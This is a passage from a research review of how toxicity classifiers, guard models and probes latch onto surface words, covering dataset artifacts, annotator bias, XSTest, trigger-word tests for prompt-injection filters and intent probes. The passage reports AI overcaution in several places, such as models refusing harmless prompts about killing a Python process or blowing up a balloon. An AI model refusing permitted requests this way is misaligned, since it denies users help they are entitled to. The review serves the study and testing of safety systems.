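| Razavi | Boosted random | 64.7% | 83.3 | 65.6 |
| Warner | By topic | 51.3% | 71.8 | 54.9 |
| Waseem | By topic | 44.4% | 80.5 | 58.4 |
| Kumar | By topic | 32.7% | 70.4 | 62.6 |

The classifier scored 80.5 on the Waseem dataset of 16,165 tweets, even though less than half of the abuse in it is explicit, which should make it hard to classify. The score was this high because of how the dataset's creators collected the tweets. Their search terms brought in many tweets about whether women should be football commentators, and these often contained sexist remarks. The words with the highest PMI for abuse in this dataset are therefore "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". The Founta dataset also comes from Twitter but is closer to a random sample, and its ten highest-PMI words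 are all swear words, slurs and insults.

The other datasets collected by topic have similar problems. "CBS" and "Hollywood" are among the best predictors of abuse in the Warner dataset, because antisemites claim that Jews control the American media. Almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" in that dataset occur in abusive posts. In the Kumar dataset, which comes from Facebook, common Arabic names such as "Nahid" correlate strongly with abuse. A search strategy can evidently link almost any word, not only identity terms, to a label.

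To test whether a classifier learns to associate football with abuse, Wiegand and colleagues trained one on the Waseem dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, though at most 5% were abusive. When they removed 25 such topic words from the dataset and trained again, F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7. Removing the 17 original search terms instead lowered it to 76.3. These are notable drops for removing about 0.2% of the vocabulary, but the classifier kept most of its performance. Some of that remaining performance probably depends on other biased words, since the researchers examined only the 100 highest-scoring words.

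In the same dataset, one account wrote 99% of the racist tweets and two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier trained on it can do well by recognising one person's usual subjects and phrases, which are little help in recognising racism from anyone else.

The comparison between sampling methods is weaker than it looks in the table because the datasets also come from different websites. Garg and colleagues describe a later experiment in which researchers applied both methods to a single large dataset. The researchers broadly confirmed the earlier findings but concluded that the source of the text mattered more than the sampling method. This doesn't affect the football example, because those words can be traced directly to the search used to collect the data.

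### Annotators who misread dialect or miss the target

Even a random sample can contain artifacts if its labelers react to certain words. Some ordinary expressions in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, look rude to outsiders. For example, "I saw his ass yesterday" just means "I saw him yesterday".

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used an existing model to estimate from a tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English. They compared these estimates with the labels in two Twitter datasets, of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets. The dialect correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller dataset (r = 0.42) and "abusive" in the larger one (r = 0.35). Its correlations with the hate speech labels were much weaker (r = −0.06 and 0.14), so annotators mostly linked the dialect with rudeness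 rather than hatred.

These correlations don't prove that the annotators were at fault. The smaller dataset began with a search for 1,000 terms from an online database of hate speech, which could easily pull in tweets that use reclaimed slurs. To test the annotation itself, Sap and colleagues collected five new ratings for each of 1,351 tweets from the two datasets under three conditions. Some annotators saw only the tweet, some also saw its likely dialect, and some were prompted to consider the author's likely race.

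Annotators given no extra information said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone, compared with 33.1% for annotators told the dialect and 30.1% for those who considered race. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating fell from 0.55 to 0.44 in both cases. The tweets were the same throughout, so part of the link between dialect and label must come from how people read the tweets. But about three-quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have given milder ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. Garg and colleagues add that information about an author can also have the opposite effect, by triggering an annotator's own prejudice.

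Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. One trained on the smaller dataset labeled 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. This calculation treats the original labels as correct, so the real gap may be larger. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

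Annotators can also miss whom a text is about. For Jigsaw's large toxicity dataset, annotators marked which groups each comment mentions. In *Supporting Online Toxicity Detection with Knowledge Graphs*, Reyero Lobo, Daga and Alani (2022) searched 18,948 comments not marked as mentioning gender or sexual orientation, using terms from a specialist database of more than 14,000 concepts. They found that 575 of the comments, or 3%, did mention these subjects. In one, which was about gender dysphoria, none of the ten annotators saw a connection with LGBT people. In another, all four annotators who considered the question missed "pansies", a homophobic slur.

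The 3% figure is rough. The database matches words regardless of context, and it treated "hon" in "Most liberals are white hon" as a transphobic slur, although it reads more naturally as short for "honey". The researchers also counted a mention as missed if fewer than half of the annotators noticed it, and they think their method overlooks other mentions. The study concerns labels for the target, not for toxicity. Still, an annotator who doesn't recognise "pansies" as a slur is less likely to recognise the insult, so familiar words become even better predictors of the label.

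### Artifacts across four platforms

To avoid the worst of these problems, Ramponi and Tonelli chose datasets whose creators had avoided simple keyword searches and followed similar definitions of hate speech. The posts came from Reddit, Twitter, the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. Ramponi and Tonelli calculated the PMI between the label "hateful" and every token, which is a word or word fragment as BERT reads it.

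Artifacts remained on all four platforms but differed between them. On Stormfront, the highest-ranked tokens mostly concern race, while on Gab many concern religion. Twitter's top ten includes "RT", which marks a retweet, as well as "Trump", "people" and the placeholder that replaces user names. None of these tokens is related to hatred, and "RT" could hardly predict anything outside Twitter.

To find tokens that predict hate across platforms, Ramponi and Tonelli rescaled each platform's scores to a common range and averaged them. "RT" dropped out of the top ten, which now begins with the plural ending "-s", followed by "white", "black", "jews" and "hate". The ending appears as a separate token when BERT's vocabulary lacks the whole word. The ending may rank first because hateful posts often refer to groups in the plural, though the researchers did not test this.

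Two annotators with backgrounds in linguistics then sorted the 200 highest-ranked tokens by whether they were potentially hateful and whether they referred to a minority identity, which divided the authentic and spurious artifacts into four classes.

| | Refers to an identity | Does not refer to an identity |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic | Slurs, including reclaimed ones | "hate", "stupid", "disgusting", "kill" |
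| Spurious | "white", "jews", "women", "muslim", "gay" | "people", "country", "kids", "illegal", "-s" |

The annotators agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69 before they discussed their differences and 0.83 afterwards. Their final lists of spurious artifacts contain 40 identity terms and about 80 other tokens, so about 120 of the 200 best predictors of hate are words that shouldn't predict it. Fairness studies had concentrated on identity terms and ignored the larger group of other tokens.

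The distinction between authentic and spurious tokens is debatable in places. "Kill" counts as authentic, while "murdered" and "genocide" count as spurious. This is defensible, since people use "kill" in threats and "murdered" in news reports. It matters which tokens count as spurious because researchers have tried to reduce bias by masking them during training.

Ramponi and Tonelli propose that everyone who publishes a dataset should also publish its top-ranked tokens, the method used to rank them, and the exact definition of each label. This would take little work. Anyone who saw "announcer" near the top of the list for the Waseem dataset would have known to be careful.

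### Questions, commands and refusals in guard model data

Much of the training data for guard models comes from language models rather than the internet. Developers who generate examples don't need to search for abuse by keyword, but language models tend to repeat themselves. Tasawong and colleagues found that the safe prompts in WildGuard's training data are typically questions, such as how to beat the competition, while the harmful ones are typically commands, such as to write a blog post shaming a teenager. Measured by local mutual information (LMI), the five tokens most strongly associated with safe prompts are the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Those associated with harmful prompts include "Write", "Create" and "Generate".

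In this dataset, words typical of safe prompts make up 33.0% of the average safe prompt and 9.6% of the average harmful one. Words typical of harmful prompts make up 16.5% of the average safe prompt and 34.4% of the average harmful one. A model could therefore learn much about the label from the grammar of the request, even though people often ask harmful questions and give harmless commands.

The responses in guard model data follow an even more regular pattern. Developers often get their harmless examples from models with safety training, which tend to refuse harmful requests, and their harmful examples from models without it. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) audited WildGuardMix and GR-Train, two datasets built in this general way. WildGuardMix was used to train WildGuard, and GR-Train was used to train GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes out its reasoning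 before giving a verdict. The table covers only responses to harmful prompts.

| Response and label | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance, unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Total | 21,286 | 43,074 |

All 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix are labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, 114 of the 19,750 refusals (0.58%) are labeled "harmful". A rule that labeled every refusal unharmful and every other response harmful would match 89% of these WildGuardMix labels and 93% of those in GR-Train, without using what the response says about the subject.

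PMI is a misleading measure of how strong this link is. Every refusal in WildGuardMix is labeled "unharmful", yet the PMI between the two is only 0.50, far below the cue word's 2.2. PMI can never exceed −log p(y), and that limit is low here because 61% of the responses are unharmful. Scores are therefore comparable only between words paired with the same label in the same dataset.

The individual labels may well be right, since a plain refusal does no harm. But WildGuardMix lacks mixed responses, which express a refusal and also contain harmful material, and GR-Train has very few of them. A model trained on these datasets has almost no examples from which to learn that a refusal doesn't make the rest of a response harmless.

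Nvidia's Aegis2 dataset has more varied safe responses. Its developers added 5,200 generated with Google's Gemma 2. Some refuse outright, while others offer different help, explain the possible harm or steer the conversation towards a safer topic. Refusal therefore identifies a smaller share of the safe responses. However, the additions don't supply the missing mixed responses, and Feng and colleagues give no count of harmful refusals in Aegis2 to compare with the other two.

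In tests, guard models trained on WildGuardMix or GR-Train misjudged mixed responses more often than those trained on Aegis2 data. This fits the audit, but the models also differ in size and design, so we can't conclude that the training data caused the difference. Testing that would require training the same model separately on each kind of data.

A count for one label alone is much weaker evidence that a phrase and a label are linked. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification*, report that 82% of the non-toxic chatbot responses in their dataset contain "I cannot" and 81% contain "I'm sorry". They conclude that models learn to associate these phrases with harmlessness. This is plausible, but they give no figures for the toxic responses, so readers cannot calculate the PMI. If 82% of the toxic responses also contained "I cannot", the phrase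 would carry no information about the label.

Their paper also gives an example of how a language model can introduce an artifact as an annotator. A chatbot tells a user how to reach the dark web and warns about the risks. The human annotator labeled the response toxic because it gave the directions. A language model labeled it non-toxic, citing its informative purpose and cautionary tone. Some readers would agree with the language model, since the directions are hardly secret. But if a language model labels thousands of responses and regularly treats a cautionary tone as a reason to label them non-toxic, the tone will predict that label, whatever the responses contain.

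### Whether a model uses the link

Inspecting a dataset can show that it contains a correlation, but not that a model trained on it uses that correlation. Feng and colleagues therefore describe the skew in the two datasets as a "statistical incentive" and then test the models separately. Wiegand and colleagues also needed the 500 new tweets to show that their classifier reacted to football.

The harmful prompts in XSTest, a benchmark for excessive caution, look like WildGuard's safe training examples. Tasawong and colleagues found that, on average, 36.2% of the words in these prompts are typical of safe prompts and only 13.5% are typical of harmful ones. A model that relied only on such words would miss most of the prompts, but WildGuard caught 91.5%, so it must have learned more than the difference between questions and commands.

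The safe prompts in JailbreakBench, another benchmark, look like WildGuard's harmful training examples. Of their words, 31.2% are typical of harmful prompts and 3.7% are typical of safe ones. On this benchmark, 31% of WildGuard's flags were wrong. Reliance on keywords would explain these errors, but the safe prompts may also be so close in subject to the harmful ones that any classifier would find them hard.

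A ranking of single tokens also leaves out word combinations and sentence structure, as Ramponi and Tonelli acknowledge, so a dataset can contain misleading links between text and labels even when the ranking shows none. Outsiders can't make such a ranking for many guard models. Feng and colleagues could not audit the training data for Llama Guard 3 or Qwen3Guard because Meta and Alibaba have not disclosed it, but they could still test the finished models by changing the words and checking whether the verdict changed.

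## Tests that isolate the words behind a decision

A tester who sees only a classifier's verdicts can paraphrase a text, or change its meaning while keeping its words, and see whether the verdict changes. Researchers who have access to the weights can also trace a score back to the words, concepts or parts of the network that produced it.

### Sentences that share words but not meaning

A hate speech classifier should flag "I hate women" and pass "I hate pizza", an example from *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023). A classifier that flags both is probably reacting to the word "hate".

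*HateCheck* (2020) turned this idea into a standard test. It has 3,728 test sentences in 29 groups, according to the dataset's page on Hugging Face. Some groups contain distinct kinds of hate, while others contain harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as a reply that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. The researchers found critical weaknesses in every commercial and academic model they tested. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the test to ten languages but dropped reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

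Few people would dispute the labels of sentences this plain, so disputed labels can't easily explain a classifier's errors on them. But a model can learn the test. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained models on HateCheck sentences and found that performance on ordinary hate speech data fell. They concluded that the models had overfitted to HateCheck's style. A good score on HateCheck is therefore weaker evidence about a classifier than a failure, which reveals a real weakness.

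*Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2023) tested three public classifiers built on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on two sets of 140 sentences from HateCheck. The sentences in one set call a protected group disgusting, vile or something similar, while those in the other condemn such remarks, as in "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." At most thresholds, all three classifiers flagged more than half of each set.

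To compare the classifiers without choosing a threshold, the researchers averaged each classifier's accuracy over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and subtracted the result from 1. A classifier that always separated the two groups would get 0, and one that gave both groups the same scores would get 0.5. The classifiers trained on Jigsaw's data and on Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, got 0.40 and 0.41. The one trained on the Twitter dataset TweetEval got 0.50.

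The measure also penalises scores that are close together, so a result that looks like a complete failure to tell abuse from its condemnation may not be one. A classifier that scored every hateful sentence 0.99 and every condemnation 0.97 would rank them perfectly and still get 0.49. The better evidence against the TweetEval classifier is that its scores for the two groups largely overlap. In practice, it would wrongly flag people who object to abuse or describe having suffered it.

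### Guard models and harmless prompts with alarming words

*XSTest* (2023) applied the same approach to chatbots that refuse harmless requests. It contains 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. A typical safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Several leading models of the time refused many of the safe prompts, and the researchers attributed this to "lexical overfitting", meaning the models were too sensitive to certain words. When asked how to blow up a balloon, one version of Meta's Llama 2 called the question "not meaningful" and did not answer it. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have since used XSTest on their own models, according to Bocconi University.

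In 2025, Tasawong and colleagues ran guard models on XSTest. The last column of the table can be calculated from the recall, the precision and the number of prompts of each kind.

| Guard model | Recall | Precision | Harmless prompts flagged, of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 91.5% | 98.4% | 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 77.0% | 95.7% | 7 |
| NemoGuard | 92.5% | 83.0% | 38 |
| ShieldGemma | 86.5% | 77.9% | 49 |
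| Aegis-Defensive | 89.0% | 70.1% | 76 |

WildGuard raised only three false alarms on XSTest, but on OR-Bench, a larger benchmark of the same kind, 60% of the prompts it flagged were harmless. The phrasing of the prompts may explain part of the difference. In XSTest's safe prompts, 29.4% of the words are typical of safe prompts in WildGuard's training data, close to the 33.0% in that data itself. In OR-Bench's safe prompts, the share is 14.6%. So a benchmark designed to expose reliance on keywords can miss it if its harmless prompts are phrased like the model's harmless training examples. OR-Bench's harmless prompts may also be closer to real harm, as with JailbreakBench.

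Changing one word in a prompt while keeping the subject the same can show whether a model is reacting to the word or the subject. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless OR-Bench prompts that chat models had refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym not associated with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models. Replacing a word that had seemed unimportant changed refusals by at most 2 points, so editing alone can't explain the fall.

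This design is strong because the request is the same before and after. The effect would be smaller for an average word, though, because the researchers chose the word in each prompt that seemed to contribute most to the refusal. The models they studied were also chat models rather than harm classifiers, although safety training teaches both to react to harmful requests.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues took 20 harmless prompts that one model almost never refused and added to the end of each a word it was especially sensitive to, usually a sexual term or slur. These words raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points more than neutral words did. But in 98.6% of its refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so it may have been responding to a changed meaning. This makes the result harder to interpret than that of the synonym test.

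### Meaningless strings and trigger words

Tasawong and colleagues tested guard models on prompts with no coherent meaning. They took the 100 words most strongly associated with harmful prompts in a guard model's training data, drew between 1 and 100 of them at random, and submitted the resulting string as a prompt. One such string was "controversial target from against:". For comparison, they also submitted strings of random words from the model's whole vocabulary. WildGuard and NemoGuard both rejected more of the keyword strings than the random ones, and rejections generally increased with the length of the keyword string.

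Individual words must be able to raise the score without a request, since the strings don't contain one. But nobody writes prompts like these, and the guard models probably saw nothing similar in training. The right verdict is also unclear. The researchers counted "harmful" as an error because the strings contain no request, but a human moderator might also hesitate over a list of menacing words. The experiment shows how the models respond to lists of words, and the same words could matter much less in a sentence with a clear meaning.

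Li and colleagues added single words to harmless prompts to test defences against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a language model is processing. Words such as "sudo" and "override" are common in examples of these attacks but also have innocent uses. The design calls for three versions of each prompt: the original, one with one of these trigger words added, and one with a random technical term of similar length and the same part of speech. If only the version with the trigger word is refused, the refusal must be due to that particular word rather than to adding a word at all.

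Li and colleagues report that a single trigger word increased false refusals by up to 50%, while the matched control words did not. Their detailed figures support a weaker conclusion. The largest increase was for the filter LakeraGuard, from 9.1% on several thousand ordinary safe prompts to 58.5% on a separate set of 113 prompts, each containing three trigger words. In the same comparison, false refusals by language models with built-in defences rose by at most 16 points. The paper gives no figures for the control words.

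In a more informative experiment, they removed the trigger words from the 113 prompts. The table shows how often five filters flagged each set.

| Filter | Ordinary safe prompts | 113 prompts with trigger words | Same prompts, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
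| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The trigger words account for about 30 points of ProtectAIv2's false alarm rate, but only 11 of the 49 points by which LakeraGuard's rate rose. Something else about those 113 prompts must explain the other 38. Deepset flags two-thirds of ordinary safe prompts, so trigger words are not its main problem. Deleting three words can also break a sentence, so this control is good but imperfect.

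Models can also react to where text appears in a prompt. Li and colleagues also put two unrelated, harmless exam questions into one prompt. After training with a defence called SecAlign, the language model Mistral failed to answer the first question 1.1% of the time and the second 89.6% of the time. For the original Mistral, the figures were 2.7% and 2.3%. The researchers counted any response without a recognisable answer as a refusal, so some of these may be unfinished answers. Even so, a filter that passed every trigger-word test could still be reacting to a sentence's position.

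### Probes without their cue words

A guard model adds cost and delay, so some developers use a probe instead. A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. According to *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), probes that monitor text as it arrives often flag harmless professional writing because it contains sensitive biological terms. Probes can therefore share a weakness of word lists, even though activations might represent the meaning of the prompt.

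*The Illusion of Intent*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested probes by removing the words that best predicted the label. Across several language models, the probes' AUC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10.

An AUC below 0.10 means that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one less than 10% of the time. If the probes had had no information to separate the two kinds of prompt, the AUC would have been about 0.5. The probes could still separate them but ranked them in the wrong order, so reversing their scores would give an AUC above 0.90.

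Suppose a probe adds 3 points for every strong cue word and 1 point for every mildly suspicious word. Each harmful prompt contains two strong cue words and scores 6, while each harmless prompt contains one mildly suspicious word and scores 1, so the AUC is 1.0. If a tester deletes the strong cue words, the harmful prompts score 0 and the harmless ones still score 1, so the AUC falls to 0.

Deleting words can also remove the harm from a prompt, which may explain part of the fall in the real experiment. "How to make a bomb" without "bomb" is no longer a dangerous question, and a perfect detector would classify it as harmless. If deletion removed the harm from every prompt, even that detector's AUC would fall to about 0.5. *The Illusion of Intent* includes a fairer test, using harmless and malicious prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent, and this also exposed weaknesses in standard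 probes. Probes lost less in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, where AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points when researchers filtered out the text that revealed a model's sycophancy, bias or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

Replacing the harmful content avoids stale labels, because the tester knows the new text is harmless. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same grammar and length, such as changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". Probes that had classified at least 98.6% of the original test prompts correctly got only 8% to 37% of the rewrites right, flagging most of them as harmful. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

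This seems to contradict the ICML result, because probes that depended on words like "bomb" should have classified the question about bread as safe. The probes seem to have relied mainly on the phrasing that the rewrites preserved. The two findings are compatible if the predictive words removed in the ICML study included ordinary ones such as "how" and "write", as in WildGuard's training data. Wang and colleagues also found that the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, so alarming vocabulary also affected them.

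The training data likely explains the reliance on phrasing. Following earlier work, Wang and colleagues took harmless prompts from one dataset and harmful ones from another, so a probe could succeed by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases was more than 95% accurate on most of the same dataset combinations.

The language models themselves did better, answering correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time when the researchers asked them directly whether a prompt was harmful. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use that understanding. They may be right, but the direct questions covered four standard datasets, not the rewritten prompts or XSTest. A fair comparison would also test the models on those harder cases.

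Some evidence also suggests that probes detect more than the visible words. *Segment-Level Coherence* reports AUROC of up to 98.85% on text in a letter-by-letter cipher, which hides any cue words, using probes trained on the original model and a version of the model fine-tuned to handle the cipher. However, the model may decode the cipher internally, so the probe could still be responding to the decoded words.

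### Dividing a score among the words

An attribution method assigns each word a share of the responsibility for a model's score. Shapley values, which come from game theory, do this by adding words in every possible order and averaging how much each one changes the score. For a text with n words, the share of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other words, |S| is the number of words in it and f is the classifier's score when only those words are present.

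Take the harmless sentence "Muslims are grieving", treat "are" as fixed and suppose that a classifier gives these invented scores:

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| "Muslims" only | 0.30 |
| "grieving" only | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.60 |

"Muslims" adds 0.25 if it is added first and 0.45 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. "Grieving" adds 0.10 or 0.30, an average of 0.20. Together they account for the full rise of 0.55. A sentence of 20 words has more than a million subsets, so software estimates the values from a sample. The method needs only the classifier's scores, so outsiders can apply it to commercial services too.

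Integrated gradients need access to the model's weights. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, so a program can move gradually from a blank input to the real sentence and track how the score responds. For each number xᵢ in the input, with blank value x′ᵢ, the attribution is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 (blank) to 1 (the full sentence). A word's attribution is the sum over its numbers. To simplify the example, let m and g run from 0 to 1 as "Muslims" and "grieving" fade in. The function 0.05 + 0.25m + 0.10g + 0.20mg reproduces all four scores in the table, and integrated gradients give 0.35 and 0.20, the same as the Shapley values.

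The two methods can disagree. If the last term were 0.20m²g, the scores in the table would stay the same, but integrated gradients would give 0.38 and 0.17. The difference comes entirely from partly faded words, which never occur in real text.

Neither method shows whether a word's influence is an error. The attribution to "Muslims" looks wrong in this example because a reader knows that the sentence is harmless. In an attack on Muslims, the same attribution could be appropriate. An attribution may also be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect what determined the score.

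Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied both methods to a RoBERTa classifier they had trained on 20,000 comments from Civil Comments. On 4,000 test comments, it was 94% accurate but caught only 62% of the toxic ones, missing 120, and it raised 118 false alarms. In the false alarms they examined, the attribution was concentrated on a single word, such as a swear word or a political term. In the misses, it was weak and spread over many words, as one would expect if the classifier had detected no sign of toxicity.

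This fits the other evidence, but the analysis rests on a few selected cases. Dhara and Sheth don't report how many of the 118 false alarms depended on one word. They also give a debatable example of a false alarm, a sarcastic comment that Hillary Clinton "sure enjoys looking down on us poor, deplorable masses". The dataset counts a comment as toxic only if at least half of its annotators called it toxic, so a sizeable minority could have agreed with the classifier.

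The pattern also depends on the method. Shapley values tended to be concentrated on a few words, while integrated gradients were spread across more of them. For one harmless comment, the words with the largest integrated gradients were "away", "war" and "to", which would not help a moderator much. An explanation that highlights only a few words is easier to read, but it can make a decision look simpler than it was.

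### Testing whole concepts

Many different words can express the same idea, so some researchers test a classifier's sensitivity to a concept. In the study that used HateCheck, Nejadgholi and colleagues adapted TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) to test how sensitive the three RoBERTa classifiers are to negative descriptions of protected groups. They filled the pattern "[group] are [word]" with 368 words of anger or disgust. They then trained a simple classifier to separate RoBERTa's internal representations of these sentences from those of random tweets. The direction v that best separates the two sets represents the concept.

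For an ordinary tweet x, the sensitivity of the abuse score to the concept is

S(x) = ∇h(x) · v

where h is the part of the model that turns the internal representation into a score. If S(x) is positive, a small step towards the concept raises the score. The usual TCAV measure is the share of tweets for which this happens. Nejadgholi and colleagues added a second measure, the average size of the increase, because a concept can raise nearly every score without raising any of them much.

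Both the Jigsaw and TweetEval classifiers gave every tweet a higher abuse score after the small step. But the average increase was 0.15 for TweetEval, compared with 0.04 for Jigsaw and 0.05 for Civil Comments. So this method also identified the TweetEval classifier as the worst, without any labelled test sentences. The agreement with HateCheck is encouraging but not strong evidence, because picking one of the three classifiers at random would give the same answer a third of the time. When the researchers replaced the protected groups with others, such as teachers and football players, the TweetEval classifier again did worst at separating insults from sentences such as "[group] were infuriated by the injustice".

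Concept tests can also show which of two cues is stronger. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022) examined an open-source toxicity classifier trained to reduce bias against identity groups. The classifier responded sensibly to the pattern "They are [adjective]". Very negative adjectives raised the toxicity score for 87% of tweets, while neutral and positive ones raised it for none.

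Naming a group changed this. For gay people, Black people and Muslims, even very positive adjectives tended to raise the score, so adding "Black people are wonderful" to a text could make the classifier more likely to label it toxic. For disabled people, very negative adjectives had no clear effect. The identity term often affected the classifier's score more than the description of the group did. The result covers only one sentence pattern, but it shows that training to equalise error rates between groups doesn't guarantee that a classifier uses the same evidence for each group.

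### Heads that settle on a label early

Planting a shortcut avoids the main weakness of attribution, because the experimenter knows which word should not matter. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) inserted one actor's name into a few positive film reviews and another's into a few negative ones, then trained the small language model GPT-2 to classify reviews. The names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews. When the researchers later put them into reviews of the opposite kind, accuracy was on average 33 points lower than with the original names. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review of the opposite kind that contained them.

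To find which parts of the network were responsible, Eshuijs and colleagues ran the model on reviews with a planted name, replaced the output of one component at a time with its output for a neutral name, and measured how much the answer changed. A few attention heads in the last layers had most of the effect. Attention heads copy information from one position in a text to another, and these attended to the name and passed on information that favoured one label.

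GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its representation of a name contains nothing from later in the review. In one illustration, the name comes before the reviewer admits to having "dozed off immediately". The attention heads took label information from the name's position, where the representation could not yet reflect the reviewer's boredom. In this sense, the model's decision began to form before it had processed the whole text. Its final answer still came from the last position, which has access to the whole review, so later words could in principle have outweighed the name.

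Switching off these heads reduced the accuracy loss from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on the original reviews by less than one point. This is better evidence than attribution alone, because the researchers intervened and the model's behaviour changed. However, the experiment used a small, old model and actors' names rather than harmful language, so guard models may handle identity terms or slurs differently.

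The experiment also shows that inspecting training data by word counts can miss a rare cue. A name that appears in 0.3% of reviews, always with the same label, has a local mutual information of only about 0.002, roughly a hundredth of the value for the cue word in the earlier example. Anyone who read only the top of the ranking would probably miss the name.

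## How much harm without slurs or threats is missed

The tests so far mostly show which words raise or lower a classifier's score, not how much implicit harm it misses. Measuring that requires harmful texts that no word list would flag, and such texts are scarce. *Sheep's Skin, Wolf's Deeds* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier analysis of seven hate speech datasets, which found that 33.4% of the texts are explicit hate and 4.2% are implicit hate. Only 0.9% convey hate through a rhetorical device such as metaphor.

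Many studies of hate speech detection also don't fully address implicit hate. Vergani reports in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (2026) that Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy reviewed 56 peer-reviewed studies from 2017 to 2025 and judged that 17 (30.4%) fully addressed it. More than half of the 56 used transformers or large language models, so outdated technology doesn't explain the gap. "Fully" is the reviewers' own rating, and some of the other 39 studies may have covered implicit hate in part.

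### Benchmarks made from a classifier's own misses

One way to find implicit harm is to take texts that people rated offensive and keep those that a classifier scores as harmless. Han and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity*, did this with 45,000 annotated social media posts. From the posts that targeted some group and that most annotators found offensive, they kept about 3,000 with the lowest Perspective scores. These "veiled" posts had an average score of 0.17, the same as random Reddit posts. Offensive posts that scored above 0.8 formed the "overt" set.

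Han and Tsvetkov then trained a BERT classifier to reproduce Perspective's classifications. It caught 97.2% of the overt posts and 1.2% of the veiled ones. Perspective had scored every overt post above 0.8 and every veiled post below 0.5, so an exact copy would catch all of the overt posts and none of the veiled ones. The result confirms that the classifier copied Perspective well, but it doesn't estimate how much veiled harm Perspective missed. One of the veiled posts, a joke about the Ku Klux Klan, contains a racial slur, and Perspective still scored it below 0.5.

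In the same experiment, Han and Tsvetkov also corrected the labels on the veiled training posts. The same kind of model then caught 76.0% of the veiled test posts, while the share of harmless posts it passed fell only from 99.6% to 94.8%. BERT could therefore recognise much of this harm, and the main obstacle was that the veiled training posts had been labelled harmless.

Nario, Lees and colleagues (2021), in *Capturing Covertly Toxic Speech via Crowdsourcing*, selected news comments with low Perspective toxicity scores in which someone had noticed an attack on an identity group but no more than 40% of the original raters had seen toxicity. New raters received instructions on covert offence. Of their ratings, 38.1% were "covertly offensive" and 49.7% were "not offensive". The raters most often cited humour and disguised spellings.

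A BERT classifier trained on ordinary toxicity labels could barely rank the covertly toxic comments above the others (AUC 0.52). Training it on the new labels as well raised the AUC to 0.59. The average score of the covertly toxic comments rose much more, from 0.21 to 0.44, but this is a poor measure of progress because the new model also scored some harmless text higher. For example, its score for a remark about a wrestling hall of fame rose from 0.016 to 0.285.

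### Benchmarks from hate groups and from a language model

For *Latent Hatred* (2021), ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues collected 4.7 million tweets posted between 2015 and 2017 by prominent accounts of US hate groups. They kept tweets with words typical of each group's ideology and removed those that contained slurs or profanity or that HateSonar, an older academic classifier, classified as offensive. They did not use Perspective scores to choose tweets. Crowdworkers labelled 4,909 of the remaining tweets as implicit hate and 13,291 as harmless, and the researchers later added more examples of implicit hate.

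| System | Implicit hate caught | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
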